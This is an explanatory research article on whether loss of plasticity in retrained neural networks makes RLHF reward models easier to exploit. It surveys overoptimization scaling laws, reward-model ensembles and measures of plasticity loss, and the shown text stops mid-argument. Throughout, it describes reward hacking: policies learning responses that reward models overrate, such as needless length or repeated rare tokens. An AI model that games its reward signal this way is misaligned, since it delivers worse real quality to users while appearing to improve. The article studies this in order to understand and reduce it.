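# Does loss of plasticity make learned reward models easier to exploit?

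## How reward models are trained and how policies exploit them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers need one because much of what people want from an AI system, such as a helpful answer or a well-told story, can't be checked with a formula. They train the reward model on judgements from people or another AI system, then use its scores to train a second network, the policy, which writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became a standard stage in building chatbots after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022.

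The reward model's score is an estimate, and a policy that learns to raise it will also learn to produce responses that the model overrates. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this reward overoptimization, or reward hacking. Separate research has found that networks trained for a long time on changing data can lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. Developers train some reward models this way, updating them as the policy changes, so loss of plasticity might worsen overoptimization. Whether it does depends partly on which network has lost plasticity and what that network does.

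### From comparisons to scores

Training usually starts from a language model already fine-tuned on example answers written by people. This model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and an annotator marks the better one. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The reward model is often a pretrained language model too, with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number.

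No annotator ever supplies a score. The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the strengths of two contestants into the odds of one beating the other. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it gives the probability that people prefer the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

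Equal scores mean a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point means 73%, and a lead of 2 points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights $\phi$ to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and the average runs over the dataset. A pair with equal scores contributes about 0.69 to the loss. If the reward model puts the right response ahead by 2 points, the contribution falls to 0.13; if it puts the wrong one ahead by 2, it rises to 2.13.

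Adding 10 to every score would leave this loss unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Comparing the raw scores of two reward models, or of one model before and after retraining, therefore requires putting them on a common scale first. The labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%, and the reward models trained for that paper ordered 60 to 75% of held-out pairs correctly. A policy therefore trains against a score that misorders many pairs from the start.

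### Training the policy, and which network supplies the reward

Developers rarely let the policy chase the score alone. The usual objective, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues set it out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

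The second term is the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the current policy. It is measured in nats, and it is zero when the policy matches $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and grows as the policy moves away. The coefficient $\tau$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

This objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\tau}$, which shows how reward errors affect the policy. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the reward model scores one of them half a point higher. The optimal policy then produces the overrated response 2.7 times as often as the other when $\tau = 0.5$, and 148 times as often when $\tau = 0.1$.

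This process involves three networks. The policy writes a response. The reward model, which has already been trained, scores it, and that score is the reward. The critic is easy to confuse with the reward model, but it belongs to the training algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common algorithm in RLHF, trains the critic alongside the policy to predict how much reward the policy will get from a given point, such as halfway through a response. PPO then compares this prediction with the actual reward and reinforces whatever did better than predicted.

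A critic predicts reward but doesn't supply it. When it predicts too much, the reward that follows is lower than the prediction, and the difference can be used to correct the critic, though critics can still go on overestimating. When a reward model scores a bad response too highly, nothing later in the loop corrects the error, because the wrong score is itself the reward that the critic learns to predict. Many games and simulated control tasks have a critic but no reward model, since the task itself provides the reward. Much of the evidence on lost plasticity comes from such tasks, so applying findings about critics to reward models requires an additional argument.

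### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, reported the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in language models. Human annotators were too expensive for measuring true quality at thousands of points during training, so the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

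The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The policy's weights never change, and the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. One prompt in the paper was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses by proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic (at 30,000 samples the selected response was a passable answer about potholes), but the averages over many prompts are smooth.

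The averages follow simple curves once the distance is written as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, Gao and colleagues found

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. They chose the best-of-$n$ form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it held. The form for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small distances.

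The best-of-$n$ gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which reaches zero at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. The paper shows its coefficients only as points on graphs, so the values used here, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, are illustrative. With these values, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when $d = 7.39$, a KL divergence of about 55 nats. It falls back to zero, its starting value, at $d = 20.1$, or about 403 nats. Raising $\beta$ by a quarter, to 0.25, moves the peak to 16 nats and lowers it to 1.01.

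| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score, $\beta = 0.20$ | Gold score, $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| 144 | 12 | 1.24 | −0.25 |

A reward model's exploitability is the true quality that a policy loses, at a given amount of optimization, by following the model's errors. The two reward models in this table are hard to tell apart while the policy stays close to its starting point, but they differ clearly later on. Measuring exploitability therefore requires a policy that optimization has moved some distance from its starting point.

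Gao and colleagues also interpret the two coefficients. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. Selecting for high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise, and if both are normally distributed, the gold score rises by only a fixed share of the proxy's rise. If the gold scores have three times the variance of the noise, that share is three quarters. The shortfall belongs to $\alpha$, and it can slow improvement in the gold score but never reverse it. The gold score declines only if the proxy fails in a new way as the policy moves beyond what the proxy's training data covered. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to failures of this kind. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook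 on RLHF, describes an odder case, in which policies repeat rare tokens because an accident of training made those tokens raise the score.

A gold reward model may share blind spots with its proxies. Lambert describes an earlier check that used human preferences directly. Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized the policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

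### What makes a reward model harder to exploit

Larger reward models are harder to exploit. In the 2022 experiments with reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher with larger reward models. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports the same tendency at a larger scale. As the KL penalty shrank, overall performance dropped steeply with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but much less with a 70-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the policy mattered less, though they compared only two sizes. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

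More preference data also helps. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did almost nothing, whereas 8,000 distinct comparisons brought a clear gain. Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In the paper's theory, the achievable gain is at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed to the policy, so the amount worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the data.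 The fit is close ($R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels), although a plain $\log M$ fits about as well for the smallest proxy. The tests also reweighted or selected responses from a fixed policy rather than training one. If growth is logarithmic, a reward model that makes poor use of half of a large dataset should lose little.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping: the policy stopped sooner on the same curve and reached no higher gold score for a given KL distance. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, they could eliminate overoptimization only by using a penalty large enough to hurt performance noticeably. They then trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and used the lowest of the five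 scores as the reward. Best-of-$n$ sampling showed no overoptimization with this reward, and PPO showed none once they added a penalty one twentieth as large as the one a single model needed. Because the five networks had the same data, at least some of the errors that a policy exploits must come from chance differences between training runs. The state of the network, including its plasticity, could therefore also matter.

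If a loss of plasticity lowers a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, that drop is poor evidence of greater exploitability when nobody has trained a policy against the model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, whatever mix of size and data produced the loss, but newer results count against relying on this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained creative-writing policies using reward models that write out a verdict in words, with or without reasoning first. The reasoning versions were more accurate on fixed story pairs at every size, yet in seven of eight matched settings the versions without reasoning produced the better policy by the gold model's ratings. In a separate comparison, a reasoning reward model saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the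 same model saved later at 82.3%. The gold model also answers without reasoning, which may have biased the ratings, and a small check with another AI judge came out close to even (42 wins in 80).

### Frozen and retrained reward models

Gao et al. and Coste et al. both froze each proxy reward model before policy training began. A frozen network does not learn, so loss of plasticity cannot affect it during that time. Any harm from lost plasticity must have occurred earlier, when the network was learning from comparisons and may have fitted them badly.

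The alternative is to collect new comparisons on the responses that the policy now writes and to retrain the reward model on them, over and over. Developers do this because it puts training data where the policy has gone, and experiments with several such rounds exist for language models. Gao and colleagues worked out what to expect in theory. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, and the total distance $d$ divides evenly among $k$ rounds with a newly trained reward model in each, the final gold score is

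$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so retraining adds $\beta d \log k$. They warn that this must fail for large $k$, where each round covers too short a distance for the curve to hold.

If the reward model loses plasticity, its coefficients might not stay constant across rounds. In the earlier example, with $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.2$ and a total distance of 7.39, the policy reaches a gold score of 1.48 with one frozen reward model and 3.53 with four rounds of successful retraining. If the reward model is somewhat worse in every round, with $\beta = 0.25$, the score falls only slightly, to 3.30, because each round is too short for the policy to exploit much of the extra error. But if retraining corrects nothing, the four rounds are equivalent to one long round against the original reward model, and the score returns to 1.48. The coefficients are invented,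 but these calculations suggest that a reward model that retraining cannot correct would do more harm than one that is slightly inaccurate.

Loss of plasticity could therefore make reward models easier to exploit in two ways. First, it could make the current scores worse, so that a policy trained against the reward model loses more true quality at a given KL divergence. This can apply to both frozen and retrained reward models, and an experimenter could test it by freezing reward models with different training histories and optimizing a policy against each. Second, it could make errors slower to correct once the policy has found them. This applies only when someone retrains the reward model, and an experimenter could test it by measuring how many new comparisons it takes before an exploited response loses its high score. A network could do well on one test and badly on the other, for example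 if its scores are excellent now but nearly impossible to change through retraining.

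## How neural networks lose plasticity and how the loss is measured

Loss of plasticity means that earlier training has left a network worse at learning something new than a fresh network of the same design. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a network learned before. A network can keep its old abilities and still learn little from new data.

Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, combine most earlier definitions into one. Take a network that has already trained on a series of tasks, and train it on one more with a fixed optimizer and a fixed budget. Then give a randomly initialized network the same training on that last task alone. In simplified notation, the loss of plasticity is

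$$C = L(\theta_{\text{carried over}}) - L(\theta_{\text{fresh}})$$

where $L$ is the error on the last task once training ends. If the first network finishes with an error of 0.30 and the fresh one with 0.20, the loss of plasticity is 0.10. A negative value means that earlier training helped. Developers rely on this when they build a reward model from a pretrained language model.

### Failing to fit and failing to generalize

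The error in this definition can be measured on the training data or on held-out data. Researchers use the word "plasticity" for both, as Lyle, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024). A network that has lost plasticity in the first sense can't fit the new data well, or takes much longer to do so. In the second sense, it fits the new data but does worse than a newly initialized network on examples it hasn't seen.

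The best-known example of the second kind is the warm-start problem, which Ash and Adams described in 2020. Data arrive in batches, and a developer trains the network to convergence after each one. The developer can continue from the existing weights, which is a warm start, or begin again from random weights using all the data so far. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) summarizes their finding that warm-started networks converged far faster but generalized worse. A warm-started reward model could likewise fit every new batch of comparisons and still mis-score unfamiliar responses more often than one trained from scratch, and the developer could not detect this from its training loss.

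An early explanation for such results was primacy bias, in which a network overfits to its first training data and this damages later learning. Nikishin and colleagues took the name from psychology in 2022 and applied it to reinforcement learning agents. According to Klein and colleagues, researchers have since moved away from this explanation towards measurable changes inside the network, such as silent neurons and growing weights.

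### Testing a network on random targets

To measure plasticity directly, an experimenter can interrupt training and see how quickly the network learns something else. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, did this every 5,000 training steps. They copied the network, trained the copy for 2,000 steps to predict random targets, recorded its final error, and resumed the original training. They repeated each test with 10 different sets of targets. Their measure of plasticity is

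$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_t^*)\big]$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights at the time of the test, $\theta_t^*$ the weights after the 2,000 steps, $\ell$ the error, and $b$ a baseline such as the variance of the targets.

The targets were $a + \sin\big(10^5 f(x;\omega_0)\big)$, where $f(x;\omega_0)$ is the output of a randomly initialized network. Multiplying by 100,000 before taking the sine makes the target vary almost at random from one input to the next. The researchers set $a$ to the trained network's average prediction because otherwise a fresh network, whose predictions start near zero, would have had a head start.

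Such targets have a variance of about 0.5, which is the baseline. Suppose a copy made at the start of training gets its error down to 0.05, and a copy made much later only gets down to 0.30. Plasticity has fallen from 0.45 to 0.20, and the loss of 0.25 is just the difference between the two errors, because the baseline cancels out.

Training on random targets tests a network's general ability to change its predictions. But a retrained reward model has to learn from new comparisons that resemble the old ones, so it could fail a test on random targets and still learn well enough in practice. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that other targets might give different numbers. For a reward model, a more relevant test would measure how well it learns from new comparisons.

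### Experiments with changing data

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that standard deep networks gradually lost plasticity until they learned no better than a shallow network. The result held across a wide range of networks and learning algorithms, and also in reinforcement learning problems. One of the group's benchmarks, Continual ImageNet, uses a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. As Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) describe it in *SingularClip*, the network learns to tell two classes apart in each task, and no class appears twice, so the classes last for 500 tasks. Later tasks are no harder than earlier ones on average, so a steady decline in performance must come from the network.

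The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can cause some of the damage. In a 2023 experiment, Lyle and colleagues used Adam, a very common optimizer, with its default settings to train a small network to memorize random labels for images of handwritten digits. They then repeatedly shuffled the labels and continued training. Training soon diverged, and most of the neurons stopped activating.

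Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and the second average adapts more slowly. Suppose the gradients suddenly become 100 times larger because the labels the network had memorized are now wrong. After ten steps with the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first average has reached about 65% of its new level and the second only about 1%. Each weight change is then about $0.65/\sqrt{0.01} = 6.5$ times its normal size. Lyle and colleagues prevented the collapse by making the second average adapt faster and enlarging a constant Adam adds to the denominator.

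This suggests that sudden changes in data do more harm than gradual ones, and 2024 experiments by Lyle and colleagues support that. The researchers shuffled between 1% and 100% of the labels in a set of photographs at a time, making smaller changes more often so that the total amount of change was equal. Shuffling 1% at a time barely interfered with learning, while shuffling 10% at a time led to a rapid decline.

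They also found that a network can lose plasticity on a task that never changes. They trained networks to predict random numbers with a constant added, then gave them new numbers to learn. The larger the constant had been, the worse the networks did on the new numbers. This could affect critics in particular, because the rewards they predict grow as the policy improves. It probably matters less for a reward model, whose loss depends only on differences between scores.

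Juliani and Ash studied agents trained with PPO, the algorithm common in RLHF. In their main task, the agent moves through a small maze, collecting blue jewels and avoiding red ones. Training ran for ten rounds of 20,000 iterations with 100 mazes in each round, and the researchers repeated every experiment with five random seeds. Between rounds they changed the data in one of three ways:

- **Permute:** they rearranged the parts of the image that the agent sees.
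- **Window:** they replaced the mazes with 100 new ones.
- **Expand:** they added 100 new mazes and kept the old ones.

Agents that kept their weights did clearly worse under the permute and window changes than agents whose weights were completely reset at the start of each round. Under the expand change, keeping the weights helped somewhat on the training mazes but hurt performance on mazes the agents hadn't seen. The new mazes in the window and expand conditions came from the same distribution as the old ones, so plasticity loss can appear without a change in the kind of data. The expand condition is the closest of the three to retraining a reward model on a growing collection of comparisons. If the result carries over, the harm would appear mainly on unfamiliar responses.

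Several remedies did worse than leaving the network alone. Plasticity injection, which freezes the old final layer and adds a new trainable one alongside it, did worse in all three conditions, and ReDo, which resets dormant neurons, did worse in the expand condition. Layer normalization, which rescales the inputs to a layer's neurons, solved the problem on the training mazes but did worse than no remedy on unseen mazes in the permute condition. The more reliable methods kept all the weights close to their initial size or values, for example by penalizing changes from them. Plasticity injection and layer normalization both worked in earlier experiments with other algorithms, so success in one setting is weak evidence that a remedy would help a reward model.

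### Dormant and saturated neurons

Many researchers look for lost plasticity in individual neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. ReLU, the simplest common choice, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training changes a neuron's incoming weights in proportion to the slope of the activation function. Researchers call a ReLU neuron dead if its sum is negative for every input. Its output and slope are then always zero, so the task error doesn't change its incoming weights.

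Sokar and colleagues introduced a broader measure in 2023, the dormancy score, which Klein and colleagues say is now widely used. For neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons, it is

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the neuron's output for input $x$ and the averages run over a sample of inputs. The score is the neuron's average activation divided by the average for its layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold $\tau$.

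If a layer has four neurons with mean activations of 0, 0.1, 1.9 and 2.0, its average is 1.0, so the neurons' scores are also 0, 0.1, 1.9 and 2.0. At a threshold of 0, one neuron (25%) is dormant, and at 0.1, two (50%) are. A network's dormancy ratio is the share of dormant neurons in all its layers except the last, so it also depends on the threshold. Two studies may report different ratios only because they used different thresholds.

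The score is also relative to the layer's average. If every activation in the layer shrinks to a hundredth of its size, no score changes. If instead the most active neuron rises from 2.0 to 78, the layer's average becomes 20 and the third neuron's score falls from 1.9 to 0.095. At a threshold of 0.1, that neuron now counts as dormant, although its output hasn't changed.

Saturation is a different problem. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Its slope, $1 - \tanh^2(z)$, is 1 at $z = 0$ but only about 0.01 at $z = 3$, where the output is 0.995. A neuron whose inputs keep it near that point is saturated. It passes back about 1% of the gradient that reaches it, so its weights hardly change. Because its output is large, the dormancy score counts it as active. Klein and colleagues cite an example from Bjorck and colleagues, who found saturated tanh outputs in the runs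 where a well-known control agent failed to learn.

The table compares four kinds of neuron, assuming an average activation of 0.5 in the layer.

| Neuron | Mean activation | Slope | Dormancy score | Can its incoming weights learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sum always negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| ReLU, sum always positive, averaging 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| tanh, sum near 3 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 1.99 | Barely |
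| tanh, sum near 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.025, which Juliani and Ash used for ReDo, the score correctly flags the dead ReLU neuron, but it misses the saturated tanh neuron and wrongly flags the last neuron, which can learn freely. The second neuron's sum is always positive, so it never uses the bend in the ReLU function and acts as a linear function. Lyle and colleagues call such neurons "zombie units". They pass gradients back, but a network with too many of them can represent only simpler functions.

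### Measures of the whole network

Feature rank measures how many independent directions a layer's outputs use. Researchers collect the outputs for a sample of inputs and compute their singular values, which give the strength of each direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that add up to a chosen share of their total, such as 99%. If the singular values are 60, 39.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two make up 99.5%, so the effective rank is 2 even though the layer has four neurons. When the rank is low, different inputs produce similar features, which makes it harder for the final layer to map them to different values. In research that Klein and colleagues review, the link between rank and performance depended on the learning rate and activation function, but a collapse to a very small rank reliably identified agents that had learned poorly.

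The weight norm, the overall size of the weights, tends to grow during training. Large weights can saturate neurons. They can also slow learning in networks with normalization layers, where doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient. If it is close to zero while the error is high, the network is stuck, and if it is very large, training becomes unstable. A small gradient with a low error may only mean that little remains to be learned.

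Curvature is how sharply the error bends as the weights change. The usual measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives. Near a minimum, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.01$, a curvature of 50 halves the distance at every step. A curvature of 250 multiplies the distance by −1.5, so each step overshoots and the error grows. High curvature therefore requires smaller steps, which slow learning.

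In 2023, Lyle and colleagues favoured curvature as an explanation for the loss of plasticity. They compared a network trained by gradient descent with one whose weights they changed at random by equal amounts. The largest curvatures grew much faster under gradient descent, so moving away from the initial weights was not enough to explain the growth. When they tested how well networks learned random targets, those from later in training improved more slowly and erratically but did not get stuck at a high error. However, Klein and colleagues report a test by Lee and colleagues that counts against curvature as the only cause. An optimizer designed to find flatter regions reduced curvature, but resetting parts of the network led to higher rewards despite leaving curvature much higher.

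### Whether dormancy is a cause or a symptom

A network whose neurons are nearly all dead can't learn, so dormancy can cause plasticity loss in extreme cases. It is less clear whether the number of dormant neurons explains the more gradual losses in ordinary training.

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tried to rule out several proposed causes of plasticity loss. They trained 128 agents on versions of a simple game that rewards an agent for naming the class of an image. The agents used DQN, an algorithm whose network predicts the future reward of each action, much as a critic does. The researchers recorded the weight norm, the number of dead neurons, the rank of the features and the rank of the weight matrices, and compared each with plasticity on random targets. They reasoned that a true cause should correlate with plasticity in the same direction under all conditions, but none of the four measures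 did. Larger weights correlated with greater plasticity loss when the images were photographs, but with slightly less when they were handwritten digits. For dead neurons, the direction depended on how the game gave out rewards. All the correlations were weak, and plasticity loss often occurred without saturated neurons.

This is good evidence against using any one of these numbers as a general gauge of plasticity, but weaker evidence that none of them is a cause. The 2024 paper by Lyle and colleagues explains that growing weights can damage a network until its neurons saturate. Gradients then stop flowing and the weights stop growing, so the most damaged networks may not have the largest weights. The paper concludes that several independent mechanisms each cause some of the loss of plasticity. Combining layer normalization with a penalty on large weights addressed more than one of these mechanisms,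 and networks with both tended to become more accurate over a sequence of 20 tasks.

In the same paper, the number of dead neurons jumps just after the labels change, when the network is mostly unlearning its old predictions. The updates in this phase tend to push a neuron's sum up or down for all inputs at once. Some of the dead neurons recover as the network begins to learn the new labels. In this experiment, the change in task first causes dormancy, and the neurons that don't recover then leave the network with less capacity for the next task.

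Juliani and Ash found that dead neurons and large weights, considered separately, were each correlated with lower performance. When they fitted a statistical model with five measures at once, the number of dead neurons no longer predicted performance on the training mazes, but the sizes of the weights and gradients did. On unseen mazes, the number of dead neurons was the only measure that still predicted performance. These correlations come from small networks and can't establish a cause, but they give some reason to track dead neurons in a reward model, where accuracy on unfamiliar responses matters most.

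Part of the difficulty may be that the dormancy score measures the wrong quantity. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, propose a score called GraMa. It has the same form, but replaces each neuron's activation with the size of the gradient that the neuron receives:

$$G_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|\nabla_i L(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|\nabla_k L(x)|}$$

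A proof for a simple ReLU network shows that any neuron with a dormancy score of zero also has a GraMa score of zero. The two measures can disagree in other networks. For example, a saturated tanh neuron will have a low GraMa score if the calculation includes the slope of its activation function, as it does in that proof.

Liu and colleagues identify three features of modern networks that make activations misleading. Residual connections sum the outputs of several branches, which hides what each neuron contributed. With activation functions other than ReLU, a neuron can learn while its output is near zero. Normalization layers rescale outputs, so their size is less informative about the neuron that produced them. Language reward models usually have all three features.

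In a simulated walking task with a residual network, ReDo missed many neurons with tiny gradients and reset others that were still learning. ReGraMa, which resets neurons with low GraMa scores, performed better there and about as well as ReDo in a simple ReLU network. The researchers tracked 1,000 low-scoring neurons, and none recovered during later training. They also varied how many low-scoring neurons they reset, and agents left with more of them performed worse. Varying the resets tests causation more directly than a correlation would, although resets can also change how an agent explores. Most of the experiments used three or four random seeds, and none used a large transformer, the type of network behind language models.

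### Explanations proposed in 2026

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2026) describes two traps that keep gradient descent from repairing a damaged network. In the first, saturated neurons receive no gradient, so their incoming weights stay fixed. In the second, two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights, called clones, produce the same output and receive the same gradient, so every update leaves them identical. The paper proves that this also holds when individual weights differ but certain sums of them match.

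The second trap was tested by continuing to train networks built with cloned neurons. The clones stayed together under ordinary gradient descent and Adam. In a simple network, a single step with random noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start separating them. A vision transformer also escaped the trap after a small disturbance, but it didn't move far from it.

Cloned neurons can be fully active and receive large gradients, so neither the dormancy score nor GraMa would detect them. This may matter for language reward models. Joudaki and colleagues trained four types of network on 40 image-classification tasks in sequence. In three of them, the share of dead neurons rose as accuracy fell. In the fourth, a vision transformer, they tracked cloned neurons instead and found the same pattern. They also argue that the two traps are a by-product of successful learning, because compressing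 features into fewer directions helps a network generalize on a fixed task but also makes its neurons more alike.

It is unclear whether larger networks are less prone to losing plasticity. In the 2023 experiments by Lyle and colleagues, wider networks lost less plasticity, but even the widest that fit on one graphics processor lost some. Joudaki and colleagues found that, on an artificial prediction task, the gap between ordinary training and a method that keeps reinitializing little-used neurons grew with network size, which suggests that scale could make the symptoms worse.

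*Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2026) treats dormancy as a consequence of weights getting stuck. On this account, weights that were optimal for an old task become a poor local optimum for the new one, and the network then learns to suppress the neurons that depend on them. In one experiment, PPO agents with ReLU had more dormant neurons than agents without it, but learned faster. This is weak evidence that dormancy is harmless, because removing ReLU also makes the network linear, which could slow learning regardless of dormancy.

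He's second experiment is more informative. It took value networks, which do a critic's job, after 20 million steps of training on a simulated running task and retrained them to fit an unrelated mathematical function. A network with many dormant neurons learned the function about as well as a randomly initialized one. He concludes that plasticity loss depends on the new task, and that a large change of task can reactivate neurons that a small change would leave dormant. The experiment shows that a network with many dormant neurons can still learn something new, but it covered only one simulated task and one function with 1,000 data points, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

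Kastner and colleagues propose that networks also lose plasticity because the singular values of their weight matrices become increasingly uneven. A matrix then passes gradients well along a few directions that earlier tasks used and weakens them along the rest. To test this, they built networks with some singular values set to 1 and the others close to zero, while keeping the overall size of the weights constant. The fewer large values a network had, the more steps it needed to learn to classify a set of handwritten digits perfectly. Because they set the unevenness before training, this is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation measured during training. It still doesn't show how much of the plasticity loss in ordinary training comes from uneven singular values.

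These explanations imply different problems for a reward model that developers retrain on new responses. If He is right, retraining on responses similar to the old ones could be harder than a complete change of task, because many weights would still be stuck at old optima. The traps that Joudaki and colleagues describe depend on the state of the network, so new comparisons alone would not remove them. If Kastner and colleagues are right, the reward model would learn most slowly about features that mattered little in earlier comparisons, and an exploit that the policy newly discovers could easily depend on such a feature.

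## Ways lost plasticity could help or hinder exploitation

Losing plasticity would make a reward model easier to exploit if the model then corrected its errors slowly, gave good and bad responses nearly the same features, or kept scoring new responses by cues that were reliable only in its earliest data. But a network with fewer working neurons may also learn fewer misleading cues, which would make it harder to exploit. These possibilities would produce different experimental results.

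### Errors that retraining corrects too slowly

When neurons stop activating or weights get stuck, the reward model learns less from each new batch of comparisons. Responses that exploit its errors then keep their high scores after retraining, so the policy keeps producing them and finds more exploits before the errors are corrected.

A simple model, invented for illustration, shows how much this could matter. In each round, the policy finds exploits that add an amount $g$ to the reward model's error, and retraining then removes a fraction $p$ of the total. If $e_n$ is the error left after round $n$, then

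$$e_{n+1} = (1-p)(e_n + g), \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad e^* = \frac{g(1-p)}{p}$$

| Error left after | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 0.4$ | $p = 0$ (frozen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2 rounds | 0.24 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 4 rounds | 0.25 | 1.31 | 4 |
| Many rounds | 0.25 | 1.50 | No limit |

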